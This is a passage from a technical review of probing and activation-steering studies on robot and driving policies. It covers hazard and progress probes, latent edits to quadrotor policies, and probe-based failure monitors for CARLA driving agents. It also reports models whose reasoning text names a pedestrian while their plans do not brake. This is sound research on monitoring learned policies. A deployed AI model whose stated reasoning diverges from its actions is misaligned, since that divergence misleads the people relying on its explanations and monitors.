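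The experiment also needs the control that adds random vectors of equal length. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and $w$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Activation vectors in π0.5's language model have 2,048 dimensions, so a random push changes the probe's score only about 2% as much as a push along $w$. If the car brakes as much after random pushes as after pushes along $w$, it is probably reacting to the disturbance. The Sokoban experiments included this control, and some random vectors redirected the agent.

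Random vectors are a fairly weak control, because later layers may be insensitive to most directions. A push along the direction of another decodable quantity, such as road curvature, is a stronger control.

### Three grades of evidence for task progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues give a formal version of this test in their study of π0.5, an imitation-trained policy. Beyond weak decodability (the probe works on familiar data) and strong decodability (it also responds correctly to changed inputs), they define a third grade of evidence, steerability, which compares actions:

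$$R_S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(\pi(\tilde z_k),\ \pi(z_k^{*})\big)$$

Here $z_k^{*}$ is the network's activation for a changed scene, and $\tilde z_k$ is its activation for the original scene after an edit that gives it the changed scene's score. $\pi(\cdot)$ is the resulting distribution of actions, and $d$ is the distance between two distributions. A low $R_S$ means that editing the activations has nearly the same effect on the actions as changing the scene. For a hazard probe, the changed scene would contain a real truck, and a low $R_S$ would require the policy to brake after the edit as it does for that truck.

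The policy had learned ten tabletop tasks from 500 demonstrations each. The accurate progress probe described earlier read layer 0 of the language model. Probes also worked on PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0.5 is built on, but much less well. Probes on π0.5 before fine-tuning did about as well as probes on the fine-tuned version, so most of the signal seems to come from large-scale robot training.

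Because the layer-0 probe did not respond to changes in the instruction, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe at layer 10. They passed the same images through the network with altered instructions and labelled those passes as no progress. An extra loss term pushed the scores for the original and altered instructions apart. The new probe's output stayed near "no progress" under an altered instruction and tracked progress under the original one, but its R² was only 0.33.

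They count this as strong decodability. However, their definition rules out retraining, and they trained this probe on the same kind of change they used to test it. It may have learned to detect that the robot's behaviour doesn't match the instruction, rather than to estimate progress on the newly named task.

On a fruit-picking task, the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction, but the robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. Layer 10 therefore contained information about the instruction that a probe could use but that did not affect the robot's choice.

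Bhardwaj and colleagues tested steering five times on each of five demonstrations, pushing the layer-0 activations along the first probe's weights by an amount meant to advance the task by 20%. The edited actions remained far from those the demonstrator took at the later stage, and the researchers conclude that progress is not steerable.

That conclusion is too broad for the experiment. Probes on all the later layers showed no change in progress after the edit, so the edit never altered the progress signal closer to the action. The policy could rely on that later signal and still produce this result. The researchers also steered only with the probe that ignored the instruction, not the one at layer 10. The size of the edit is unclear too, since the main text defines it as a step of 0.2 while the appendix treats the same symbol as a target value. The researchers acknowledge that they tried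 only one direction, layer and magnitude.

### Edits that changed what robots did

Steering works for some quantities in the same family of policies. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained probes to read motion commands from the activations of π0 and π0-FAST, two imitation-trained policies, then shifted the activations along the probes' weights. Larger shifts generally changed the commanded motion more, and one would want a similarly graded response when steering a hazard score.

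They then steered π0.5 while it controlled a real arm. The task was to pick up a mug of coffee by the handle, because a grasp by the rim puts a gripper finger in the liquid. The unedited policy used the handle in 14% of 50 runs. Asking for the handle in the instruction raised this to 46%, and editing the policy's activations along a probe for grasp type raised it to 74%. In another test, the robot had to pick a banana rather than a metal fork to put in a blender. It chose the banana in 52% of runs without the edit and in all 50 with it.

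These probes predict what the robot will do, so they come closer than the progress probe to detecting a forecast that the policy uses. But the choice of object and grip is part of a plan, and a network can represent a plan to grasp the rim without representing that doing so will spoil the coffee.

The main comparisons included another steering method but no random directions. That method, from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), overwrites neurons whose output weights correspond to words such as "fast" or "slow". On a wine-bottle task, it lowered the share of preferred grasps from 28% to 3%, while the probe-based edit raised the share to 73%. The effect therefore depends on which edit is made.

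Häon and colleagues' simulations show why opposite edits are a useful control. When they overwrote the "fast" neurons, the arm controlled by the imitation-trained OpenVLA moved 28% further on average than when they overwrote the "slow" ones. If the edits merely disturbed the model, both should affect the arm in much the same way. The strength of the effect varied widely, however, and was close to zero in at least one configuration.

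### Editing risk in flying robots

The most direct attempt to make a policy more cautious is *Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025), which edits the activations of a PPO policy that flies small quadrotors through a room of obstacles. The policy was trained with a reward that favoured progress towards a goal and penalised collisions and near misses. Separate small networks encode the quadrotor's own state, its two nearest neighbours and a 3-by-3 grid of distances to obstacles. The policy combines these encodings into a list of 30 numbers, which the method edits.

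A classifier first detects risky activations. Das and colleagues labelled an activation unsafe if a collision followed within 250 steps, which is 2.5 seconds at the control rate of their real quadrotors. They trained a small non-linear network on these labels, and it was about 98% accurate. The policy runs unchanged as long as the network outputs "safe".

After three unsafe outputs in a row, a second network supplies replacement activations. Das and colleagues trained it only on the approach to collisions, to predict from recent activations what they would be ten steps later, or at the collision itself if that came sooner:

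$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \big\lVert E_\theta(z_{t-n},\dots,z_t) - z_{\min(t+10,\ t_c)} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $E_\theta$ is the predicting network, $n$ sets how far back its input reaches, and $t_c$ is the time of the collision. The program replaces the current activations with the predicted ones, but only in the parts that encode neighbours and obstacles. The policy then receives activations predicted for a moment slightly nearer to a crash, which should make it take evasive action sooner.

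The researchers tested this in simulation on 2,600 starting configurations with eight quadrotors each. They picked configurations in which the unedited policy led to at least one collision, and removed all randomness from the simulator so that each run would repeat exactly.

| What replaces the flagged activations | Total collisions | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unedited policy) | 5,623 | 0 |
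| Predicted pre-collision activations | 583 | 2,175 |
| The most similar stored pre-collision activations | 2,678 | 1,307 |
| Activations with "unsafe" features adjusted | 2,896 | 1,320 |
| A compressed version (Barlow Twins) | 3,355 | 919 |
| A compressed version (UMAP) | 3,766 | 491 |
| A compressed version (autoencoder) | 37,749 | 215 |
| Predicted activations, including the own-state part | 67,951 | 128 |

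The best edit cut collisions by 90%, but the share of quadrotors that reached their goals without colliding rose only from 58% to 64%. Since 84% of runs had no collision, roughly a fifth of the quadrotors must have avoided collisions without reaching their goals.

Das and colleagues also ran the method on real Crazyflie quadrotors, with both networks on board. In two tasks where four quadrotors crossed paths among obstacles, the unedited policy led to collisions and the edited one did not. They present these flights as demonstrations and do not report collision rates.

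### Did the quadrotors use a forecast?

The researchers tested only configurations where the unedited policy crashed, so any edit that altered the flight paths had some chance of preventing the crash. The two better compression methods were meant to move activations towards safe ones, the opposite of amplifying risk, yet they cut collisions by 33% and 40%. The comparison doesn't include a random edit of matched size, which would show how much of the improvement comes from disturbance alone.

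Disturbance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the predicted activations did far better than the compressed ones. The improvement also held when Das and colleagues restored the simulator's noise and averaged over ten runs. When the classifier flagged only the last 50 steps before a collision, 1,124 collisions remained, nearly twice as many as when it flagged the last 250.

Even so, the network's design suggests a simpler explanation than a hazard forecast. All information about obstacles reaches the rotors through the edited activations, so changing them was bound to affect the flight. The edited part also lacks much of the information needed to forecast a collision with a fixed obstacle, because the quadrotor's own velocity enters through the unedited part. The neighbours' relative velocities give only indirect evidence of it.

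The edited part can easily encode how close the obstacles are now. On a collision course they are closer ten steps later, so the edit may have the same effect as showing the policy a nearer obstacle. A policy that only turns away from nearby objects would respond the same way. Das and colleagues also tried editing a later layer, where speed and distance have been combined and a collision forecast could exist. The quadrotors flew even worse than when the edit included the own-state part. The experiment shows that a learned edit can push this policy towards safer actions, but it gives little reason to think that the policy forecasts collisions.

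### How an edit can mislead

An edit can produce activations that the network never computes by itself. In the truck example, removing the hazard component left the speed activation at −0.6. If that activation is never negative in ordinary driving, the later layers were never trained on such values, and we can learn little about hazards from what the car does next. The quadrotors were a severe case of this problem, with collisions rising to 60,547 when the second network predicted 30 steps ahead instead of ten.

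One safeguard is to compare the size of the edit with the distances between ordinary activations. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, did this for small transformers and found that 99.2% of the edits in one test moved the activations no further than the largest distance between any two of four ordinary cases. Erramilli notes that an edit of ordinary size can still produce activations unlike those that normally occur.

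A hazard direction may also encode speed or position. Adding (0.6, 0.8) in the truck example raises the speed activation more than the gap activation. A policy that only keeps to a speed limit would then slow down, and an observer could mistake this for caution. Adding (1.67, 0) raises the hazard score by the same 5 points but doesn't change the speed activation. If the car still brakes, a false speed reading can't be the reason. In a real network, the researcher has to guess which other quantities to hold fixed.

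Removal has a different weakness, because a network may store the same information more than once. If the hazard is also encoded in other tokens, or in a form that a linear probe can't read, deleting one copy may leave the driving unchanged even though the policy depends on the forecast. Fitting a new probe after the removal shows whether the hazard is still linearly decodable. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging over tokens lost information critical to the actions. A direction fitted to such an average may therefore miss information the policy uses, although Buurmeijer and colleagues steered successfully with directions of this kind.

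The outcome must be what the vehicle does, not what another probe reports. Erramilli works out the difference for a linear system in which a program keeps pushing along one direction until the probe reports the target value. Let $\hat e_0$ be the distance to the target that the probe reports at the start, and $m_0$ the true value minus the reported one at that moment. Each push changes the reported value in proportion to $g_E$ and the true one in proportion to $g_T$. When the probe reports success, the true value still misses the target by

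$$e = -m_0 - \left(\frac{g_T}{g_E} - 1\right)\hat e_0.$$

Suppose the probe correctly reports a starting distance of 10 from the target, but the true quantity changes by only 0.6 for every change of 1 in the probe's output. When the probe shows no error, the true value is still 4 short of the target. Erramilli tested the full formula on 12 small transformers whose true target was known, and the formula's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final errors. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that their method guarantees only the probe's output, and they measure the robot's behaviour separately.

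### Encoded but unused

Sometimes a network contains the right information and still gives the wrong output. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about road scenes but do not drive. They used the CARLA simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers is on. They asked each model about the difference and fitted linear probes to the activations it uses to produce its answer.

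They also tried steering, pushing the activations along the probe's direction at five strengths and asking for a description of the scene each time. They counted a success if, at any strength, the description switched to the other blinker and otherwise stayed accurate. The table gives the results for a truck 5 metres ahead, excluding cases where the description did not name the correct blinker before steering.

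| Model | Probe accuracy | Correct answers | Descriptions changed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 36 of 47 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.9% | 100.0% | 32 of 33 |
| VST, after reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 81.0% | 42 of 42 |
| VST, before reinforcement learning | 98.1% | 58.0% | 37 of 38 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.9% | 50.0% | 26 of 31 |
| DriveFusionQA | 89.2% | 50.0% | 15 of 17 |

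InternVL3.5 answered no better than chance, although a probe could decode the correct answer almost perfectly. Part of the cause may be how the model chooses its final words, since Theodoridis and colleagues found that, for some questions, near-synonyms of the right answer received some of the probability that would otherwise have gone to it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar gap in VLAs. Probes could decode the link between instruction and scene with over 99% accuracy, and the paper locates the problem in the later layers that produce the action.

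Steering success does not track whether a model uses the information. Pushing along the blinker direction changed most of InternVL3.5's descriptions, even though the model did not use the same information to answer correctly. Ovis2.5 answered every question correctly but had the lowest steering success rate, 77%. All these rates are probably inflated, because a push counted as a success if it worked at any of five strengths, and there were no random directions for comparison. Still, the results show that a push can change an output even when the model does not properly use the information on its own.

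Steering can also fail on information that a probe can decode. In DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, a probe predicted the number of pedestrians ahead with 82% accuracy at 5 metres. Steering from one pedestrian to two worked in only 3 of 38 cases. The model often gave a stock reply instead, saying that the car was driving forward slowly. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakened the link between the count and the output, but they did not search thoroughly for a better layer or steering strength.

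## Forecasts read from driving policies

Two studies applied probes to networks that choose a car's actions rather than only describe a road scene. Jeon and colleagues tried to decode where the surrounding vehicles would go, and Liang and colleagues tried to predict when a driving policy was about to fail. Neither study decoded expected reward, but both concern the next few seconds of driving, when a forecast would matter most.

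### Where the other cars will be

Jeon and colleagues trained two small policies on traffic recorded in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One learned by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, on up to 80,000 scenes, and the other learned from reward, using PPO, on up to 10,000. Both receive numerical descriptions, not camera images, of the car, up to 127 surrounding vehicles and the nearest 200 points of the road map. The cloned policy receives five time steps and the PPO policy only the current one. The researchers also probed SMART, an imitation-trained model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once.

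A linear probe predicts which cell of an 8 × 8 grid, covering a square of 100 by 100 metres around the car, a given vehicle will occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. Each cell is 12.5 metres wide, about the distance a car covers in a second at 45 km/h, so the forecast is too coarse to distinguish a near miss from a collision. The score is the macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each cell and averages the results, so rarely occupied cells count as much as common ones.

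Jeon and colleagues subtracted the score of the raw-input baseline. The table shows what remained.

| Training scenes | Cloned policy, 1 s ahead | Cloned policy, 4 s ahead | PPO policy, 1 s ahead | PPO policy, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.056 | −0.008 |
| 80,000 | 0.061 | 0.016 | – | – |

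The PPO policy's gain appeared early as the number of scenes increased and then shrank, even though its driving kept improving. At 10,000 scenes, its activations predicted other vehicles four seconds ahead no better than its raw inputs did. According to the paper's main text, the PPO gain was still larger than the cloned policy's at that point, but in the detailed figures it was larger only for the two-second forecast, and barely (0.047 against 0.045).

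The reward gave the PPO policy an incentive to look further ahead. With its discount of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a collision four seconds away still counts for two-thirds as much as an immediate one. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policy came to favour the near future, perhaps because a single time step gives it little information about motion. A higher baseline is another possible reason for the smaller gain. The raw-input probe also scored higher for the PPO policy than for the cloned one, which they attribute to more predictable traffic when reward-trained vehicles interact. If traffic becomes easier to predict as the policies improve, the gain over this baseline can shrink even if the network's activations hold as much information as before.

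Even the positive gains may not reflect much forecasting. Extrapolating a vehicle's path at constant speed requires multiplying its speed by its direction of travel, and a linear probe on the raw inputs can't compute that product. If the network computed only this product, a probe on its activations would still beat the raw-input baseline. Comparing the activation probe with a constant-speed extrapolation would show whether the activations contain any further information about the vehicle's path.

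The car's own future was much easier to decode than the futures of surrounding vehicles. For the cloned policy, macro F1 was above 0.5 for the car and below 0.1 for the other vehicles. For the PPO policy with 10,000 scenes, the gain over raw input for the car's own future was between 0.28 and 0.34 at all four horizons. Four seconds ahead, this policy's activations made the car's position much easier to predict than raw input did, but they did not improve predictions of other vehicles' positions. This fits the theory that an actor retains the information needed to choose actions, which may include its own route but not a separate forecast for every car nearby.

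A useful hazard forecast would at least focus on the vehicles that matter. With more training data, the probe's advantage over raw input shifted towards vehicles that would be close to the car one second later. But among these, the representation didn't clearly favour approaching vehicles over receding ones.

The policies also depended on traffic in ways unrelated to danger. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, both policies drove worse and left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contained few empty roads. Perhaps the policies had learned to use other cars as a clue to where the road goes.

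### The last second before a collision

Jeon and colleagues then looked at how the probe's output changes before a crash. For each grid cell, they took the average probability $w$ that the probe gave to a surrounding vehicle being there in a ten-step window before the collision, and compared it with the average $a$ for that cell over whole episodes:

$$\text{change} = \frac{w - a}{a}$$

If the probe usually gives a cell a probability of 2% but gives it 5% before collisions, the relative change is 1.5. A policy that anticipated the collision should show a rise around the other vehicle two to four seconds beforehand. In the cloned policy, the rise was weak and scattered until the last ten steps, when it became concentrated around that vehicle. The PPO policy showed a similar pattern in the part of the map that had enough collisions to analyse. One second before a crash is generally too late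 to avoid it, and the researchers conclude that both policies emphasise the dangerous vehicle too late.

This conclusion holds for the crashes studied but may not apply to the policies' driving in general, because the analysis leaves out any collision that a policy forecast and avoided. Measuring how early the signal usually rises would require including near misses in which the policy braked in time.

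The rise in the last second isn't clear evidence of a forecast either. By then the other vehicle is already close, so a signal that only tracked its present position would rise too. The analysis compares the probe with its own average over the episode rather than with a raw-input probe, so it can't distinguish a forecast from such a signal.

### Editing another car's predicted position

To test whether the forecasts influence the car's plan, Jeon and colleagues edited them. The early layers hold 128 numbers $g_o$ for each surrounding vehicle $o$. The researchers added the probe's weights for a chosen grid cell $l$, averaged over the set $S$ of forecast times:

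$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} w^{(s)}_l$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. A second probe then decoded the car's own planned path from later activations. In the "adaptiveness" tests, the edit changed another vehicle's predicted path in a way that should change the car's plan, for example by putting that vehicle in the car's way. In the "recovery" tests, the edit replaced a wrong prediction with the right one. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed as intended.

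| Test | Cloned policy | PPO policy | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptiveness: change route | 20 of 23 | 12 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Adaptiveness: speed up | 4 of 15 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 18 |
| Adaptiveness: slow down | 4 of 5 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
| Recovery | 8 of 16 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Total reported | 36 of 59 | 37 of 58 | 40 of 64 |

The paper reports that correcting mistaken predictions improves the car's planning. For the reward-trained (PPO) policy, the evidence for this is five cases. All five succeeded, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 48%. The other 53 PPO cases support only the weaker claim that changing the prediction often changes the decoded plan.

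The more serious limitation is that the researchers also used a probe to measure the outcome, instead of letting the edited policy drive and counting its collisions. The PPO policy outputs only its next action, so a decoded position four seconds ahead is an interpretation of its activations, not a plan the car must follow. The edit may have changed that interpretation without changing the steering or speed. The network's own output after the edit would have been a better measure, and obtaining it would have taken almost no extra work.

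The totals include no random edits for comparison, which would also help to interpret them. The paper shows the effect of editing a randomly chosen cell in only a few recovery cases. In some of these the decoded plan did not change, and in one it began to zigzag. The comparison would be especially useful for the cloned policy, whose plans readily changed route or slowed down but rarely sped up. A general disturbance of the network could produce the same pattern.

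### A risk score for every car, lane and plan

Liang and colleagues predicted failure directly rather than the positions of individual vehicles. Their Structured Representation Probe runs alongside three frozen policies, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, that drive in the CARLA simulator. Liang and colleagues don't describe how these policies were trained. A comparison table in *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists an expert driver called Think2Drive for UniAD and VAD, which supports the view that those two were trained by imitation. Neither paper describes how DriveTransformer was trained, so it is less certain that it also learned by imitation.

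The three policies keep separate vectors for different parts of the scene. "Actor" vectors describe other road users, "ego" vectors describe the car's own motion and plan, and "map" vectors describe features such as lanes and stop lines. The probe has one set of weights for each kind and gives every vector its own risk score:

$$\ell_n = w_{s(n)}^{\top}\tilde x_n + b_{s(n)}, \qquad s(n) \in \{\text{actor},\ \text{ego},\ \text{map}\}$$

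Here $\tilde x_n$ is the rescaled vector of element $n$, and $s(n)$ is its kind. A warning system needs one number per moment, so the probe combines the $N$ scores by log-mean-exp pooling and squashes the result as a logistic probe does:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n/\tau}\right)\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$, which Liang and colleagues set to 1, determines how much the highest scores dominate. The pooled score before squashing always lies between the mean and the maximum of the individual scores.

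Suppose a scene has ten elements, of which the stopped truck scores 3 and the other nine score −4. The mean is −3.3, which gives a risk of 0.04 because the harmless elements outweigh the truck. The maximum is 3, which gives a risk of 0.95, but a single noisy score could set off the alarm. Log-mean-exp pooling gives 0.71 before squashing and a risk of 0.67.

Dividing by $N$ keeps the score from rising merely because the scene has more elements, so duplicating every element would not change it. But ten more harmless parked cars would lower the risk in the example from 0.67 to 0.51, although the truck is just as dangerous. A threshold between those values would trigger a warning on the emptier street but not on the busier one. In practice, the pooling made a modest difference, raising PR-AUC on DriveTransformer from 0.251 with mean pooling to 0.261.

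The probe learns from the two-second hazard labels described earlier. During training, three extra outputs separately predict collisions with moving road users, collisions with static objects and rule violations. Their error helps train the shared weights, but the alarm uses only $r$. Removing the extra outputs lowered the ROC-AUC on DriveTransformer from 0.833 to 0.793.

### More accurate moments, but not more events

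Liang and colleagues compared their probe with three monitors that use the policy's outputs. The strongest of the three on most measures was temporal consistency, which tracks how much the policy's recent plans and controls change. The table shows results on the 44 test routes, with each alarm threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe steps.

| Policy | Monitor | ROC-AUC | Share of dangerous steps flagged | Event recall | Penalised lead time |
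|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.145 | 0.505 | 0.63 s |
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 0.300 | 0.497 | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.175 | 0.573 | 0.77 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 0.439 | 0.725 | 1.12 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.280 | 0.723 | 1.16 s |
| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 0.559 | 0.713 | 1.23 s |

On DriveTransformer, the probe flagged about twice as many dangerous steps as temporal consistency did, but it did not warn of more events. Its additional flags must have come mostly in events that already had a flag. These flags still have some value because a persistent alarm is easier to trust than a brief one, but half of the failures had no alert in the preceding two seconds. The probe clearly increased the number of failures with a warning only on UniAD.

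Some failures were easier to predict than others. On DriveTransformer, the output trained for collisions with moving road users detected 55% of them, while the output for rule violations detected 86%. A red light or a guardrail doesn't move, so its position and the car's current motion already indicate much of the danger. A collision with another moving vehicle also depends on what that vehicle does next, which Jeon and colleagues found hard to decode from their own policies.

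### What the warning draws on

The ego vectors turned out to matter most for the alarms on DriveTransformer. Liang and colleagues retrained the probe with different combinations of inputs:

| Vectors given to the probe | ROC-AUC | Event recall | Penalised lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.833 | 0.497 | 0.70 s |
| Ego only | 0.795 | 0.495 | 0.70 s |
| Actor only | 0.812 | 0.394 | 0.56 s |
| Map only | 0.784 | 0.372 | 0.52 s |
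| Actor and map, no ego | 0.784 | 0.310 | 0.50 s |

The probe warned of as many events, and as early, with only the ego vectors as with all its inputs. On a new set of routes, removing the ego vectors from an already trained probe had a similarly large effect, reducing event recall from 0.681 to 0.411. Removing the map vectors had little effect.

These vectors encode the car's motion and intended manoeuvre, so the probe may be detecting risky behaviour, such as approaching a junction too fast, without any representation of the collision that might follow. A model trained on the same labels, but using the car's speed, recent acceleration and planned path instead of activations, would show how well those quantities alone predict failure. It would be a fairer comparison than temporal consistency, which uses some of this information but only as a hand-designed summary of recent changes.

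All three competing monitors and all the alternative probes work from the policy's own outputs or activations. The study has no baseline that uses an encoder from outside the policy, the raw input, or an untrained copy of the policy. So the results show that a trained probe on the activations beats the competing monitors at ranking moments by danger, but they don't show that the policy computed anything about the coming failure. A separate network trained on the same camera images and labels might do as well. General image encoders did nearly as well in Zhang and colleagues' robot tasks.

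The positive labels also come only from failures the policy went on to commit, so a high score before a crash may well reflect information the policy contained but didn't use.

The probe worked on unfamiliar roads. Liang and colleagues froze its weights and ran it on 220 new Bench2Drive routes and on 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, Leaderboard 2.0. ROC-AUC was between 0.807 and 0.923 on the first set and between 0.769 and 0.878 on the second. They also kept the alarm thresholds chosen on the original validation routes, which is more realistic than the main comparison, where they used the test data's labels to apply the 5% limit.

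| Policy | New routes: safe steps flagged | New routes: event recall | Leaderboard 2.0: safe steps flagged | Leaderboard 2.0: event recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 6.4% | 0.723 | 2.9% | 0.684 |
| UniAD | 5.5% | 0.719 | 5.6% | 0.500 |
| VAD | 2.7% | 0.690 | 2.8% | 0.647 |

The false-positive rate stayed fairly close to its target, which is encouraging because the threshold was set elsewhere. DriveTransformer's event recall was higher than on the original test routes, even though its ROC-AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.807. The new routes probably contained failures that were easier to catch, so the higher recall doesn't show that the probe improved. The 20 Leaderboard routes contain too few events for precise comparisons.

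The probe is cheap to run. It has between 800 and 2,300 weights and adds at most 2.7% to the policy's computing time.

### Hazards in a predicted scene

In both driving studies, the labels described future events, so a probe could learn to make the forecast itself from facts about the present. Xie and colleagues designed their study to remove that possibility. SafeDriveVLA, their imitation-trained driving policy, works with a separate world model that predicts future scene features from the current features and a sequence of actions. A frozen video encoder, V-JEPA 2, supplies the current features.

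They trained a small probe to detect current hazards from features of real frames, using a flag in the recorded expert drives as the label. They then applied the probe to the world model's predictions, testing it on 5,095 clips that began without a hazard. The table gives the ROC-AUC for detecting a hazard at each later time.

| Time ahead | Features of the first frame | Predicted features | Features of the actual later frame |
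|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 s | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 s | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 s | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 s | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The probe never learned to forecast, so the improvement over the first-frame baseline must come from the predicted features. But the world model also received the expert's actual future actions. If the expert brakes two seconds later, that braking is evidence of a hazard, and the predicted features may encode it. Xie and colleagues tested altered actions, but they measured only how far the predicted features moved from the real ones, not how well the probe still detected hazards. The first-frame baseline is also weak, because they didn't train a probe to predict later hazards from that frame.

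These forecasts come from the world model, not from the policy's activations. The policy receives the world model's predictions for following the current instruction. Adding these predictions raised the share of instructions it carried out on empty roads from 59.8% to 83.0%, but on routes with unsafe instructions, collisions fell only from 40 to 38. So the predicted scenes mainly made the car more likely to follow safe instructions.

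### Recognising a hazard without braking

A policy's behavior when a hazard appears can also show whether the policy represents that hazard. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes. They placed the object where the policy's car would reach it in half a second to two seconds, and left the rest of the image unchanged. They compared each policy's four-second plan for the edited scene with its plan for the original, so any difference came from the object.

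They tested four VLAs and two models built on video generators. Most of the plans still led to a collision. Even in the best case, when the VLA Alpamayo 1.5 had two seconds to react to a standing pedestrian, 62% of its plans were unsafe. Another VLA, AutoVLA, hardly reacted in many scenes. With a crossing pedestrian, 35% of its plans shifted by less than five centimetres on average. The results were almost the same without the cases where even hard braking couldn't have prevented a collision.

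Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, generate a short reasoning text before they output a plan. When a pedestrian was in the way, the text usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, but the plan usually didn't brake enough. Both models still collided in most scenes even with an explicit instruction to stop immediately. A probe on such a model might therefore detect the pedestrian perfectly and still be a poor predictor of whether the car will brake.

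Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, reached a similar conclusion by intervening in Alpamayo 1.5. The model's visual features contained evidence of the hazard, but this evidence had little effect on its braking. When they supplied the missing constraint while the model's frozen action generator was forming its plan, the rate at which plans intruded on the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The generator could evidently produce a braking plan when given that constraint.

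Reward training might fix this, since a collision penalty favors policies that react. Theodoridis and colleagues could test this on two models, ReCogDrive and SimWAM, whose developers released a version from each training stage. The table shows how much seeing the object increased the share of safe plans, in percentage points, for cars below 20 km/h with two seconds to react. The ordinary driving score, a standard benchmark measure that includes collisions and progress, was also the reward in the last stage.

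| Model | Training stage | Ordinary driving score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | Fine-tuned vision-language model | 84.1 | 2.38 | 4.99 | 10.39 |
| ReCogDrive | Imitation | 86.5 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 4.88 |
| ReCogDrive | Reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 3.29 |
| SimWAM | Imitation | 90.3 | 0.45 | 2.10 | 6.13 |
| SimWAM | Reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 4.14 |

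The reactions weakened while the ordinary score rose, probably because imminent hazards were rare in the training scenes, so the collision term seldom rewarded hard braking. The largest drop, between ReCogDrive's first two stages, is harder to interpret because the part of the network that outputs actions also changed. Still, a collision penalty in the reward evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy will respond to a hazard, let alone forecast one.

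Theodoridis and colleagues gave ReCogDrive a short further round of imitation training. They kept its vision-language model frozen and trained only its action head, for 276 steps, on edited scenes with artificial braking plans as targets. Showing the model the object raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 points before this training and by 41.4 points after it. The share of safe plans also rose, from 6.8% to 54.2%, on unedited images with a real, nearly stationary vehicle ahead, where the researchers changed only the speed reported to the model.

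They infer that the frozen layers already encoded whether the path was blocked. The retrained action head is in effect a large non-linear probe whose output drives the car, and like any powerful probe, it may have computed part of the answer from more basic visual features. But the result shows that the frozen features contained enough information for much better braking, and that the original action head had not learned to use it.

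### The missing study of reward components

Probes for position, failure and the presence of a hazard don't show how much future reward a policy expects or which components of the reward it would come from. A limited search in October 2026 found no study that decodes named reward components, such as progress or collision penalty, from the activations of a reward-trained driving actor. Benabdelouahad and colleagues' comparison of three driving rewards comes close, but it measured attention.

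Some driving agents output such forecasts directly, so no probe is needed to read them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) trained agents for a simulated highway with a separate output for each of three rewards: changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. Each output estimates the future reward of that type for each of five possible actions. The agents were designed to make these forecasts, so the forecasts' accuracy is not evidence of whether an ordinary actor would develop them. The three outputs cover only the positive rewards, and the collision penalty has no output of its own.

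A better subject for a probe already exists. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies by reinforcement learning with a reward made of named terms for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort. The weights of these terms vary randomly during training, and the policy receives them as an input. The collision term is

$$r_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha_{\text{col}} + 0.1\,v)\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{col}},$$

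where $v$ is the speed, $\mathbb{1}_{\text{col}}$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_{\text{col}}$ ranges from 0 to 3.

Researchers could show the policy the same scene with different values of the collision weight $\alpha_{\text{col}}$. At a speed of 10, the penalty for a collision is 1 when $\alpha_{\text{col}}$ is 0 and 4 when it is 3. If the chance of a collision stays the same, a probe for the expected collision penalty should output four times as much in the second case, while the output of a probe for the chance of a collision should not change. The policy may drive more carefully when the penalty is higher, so researchers would have to measure both the expected penalty and the chance of a collision by running the simulator from the same state with each weight.

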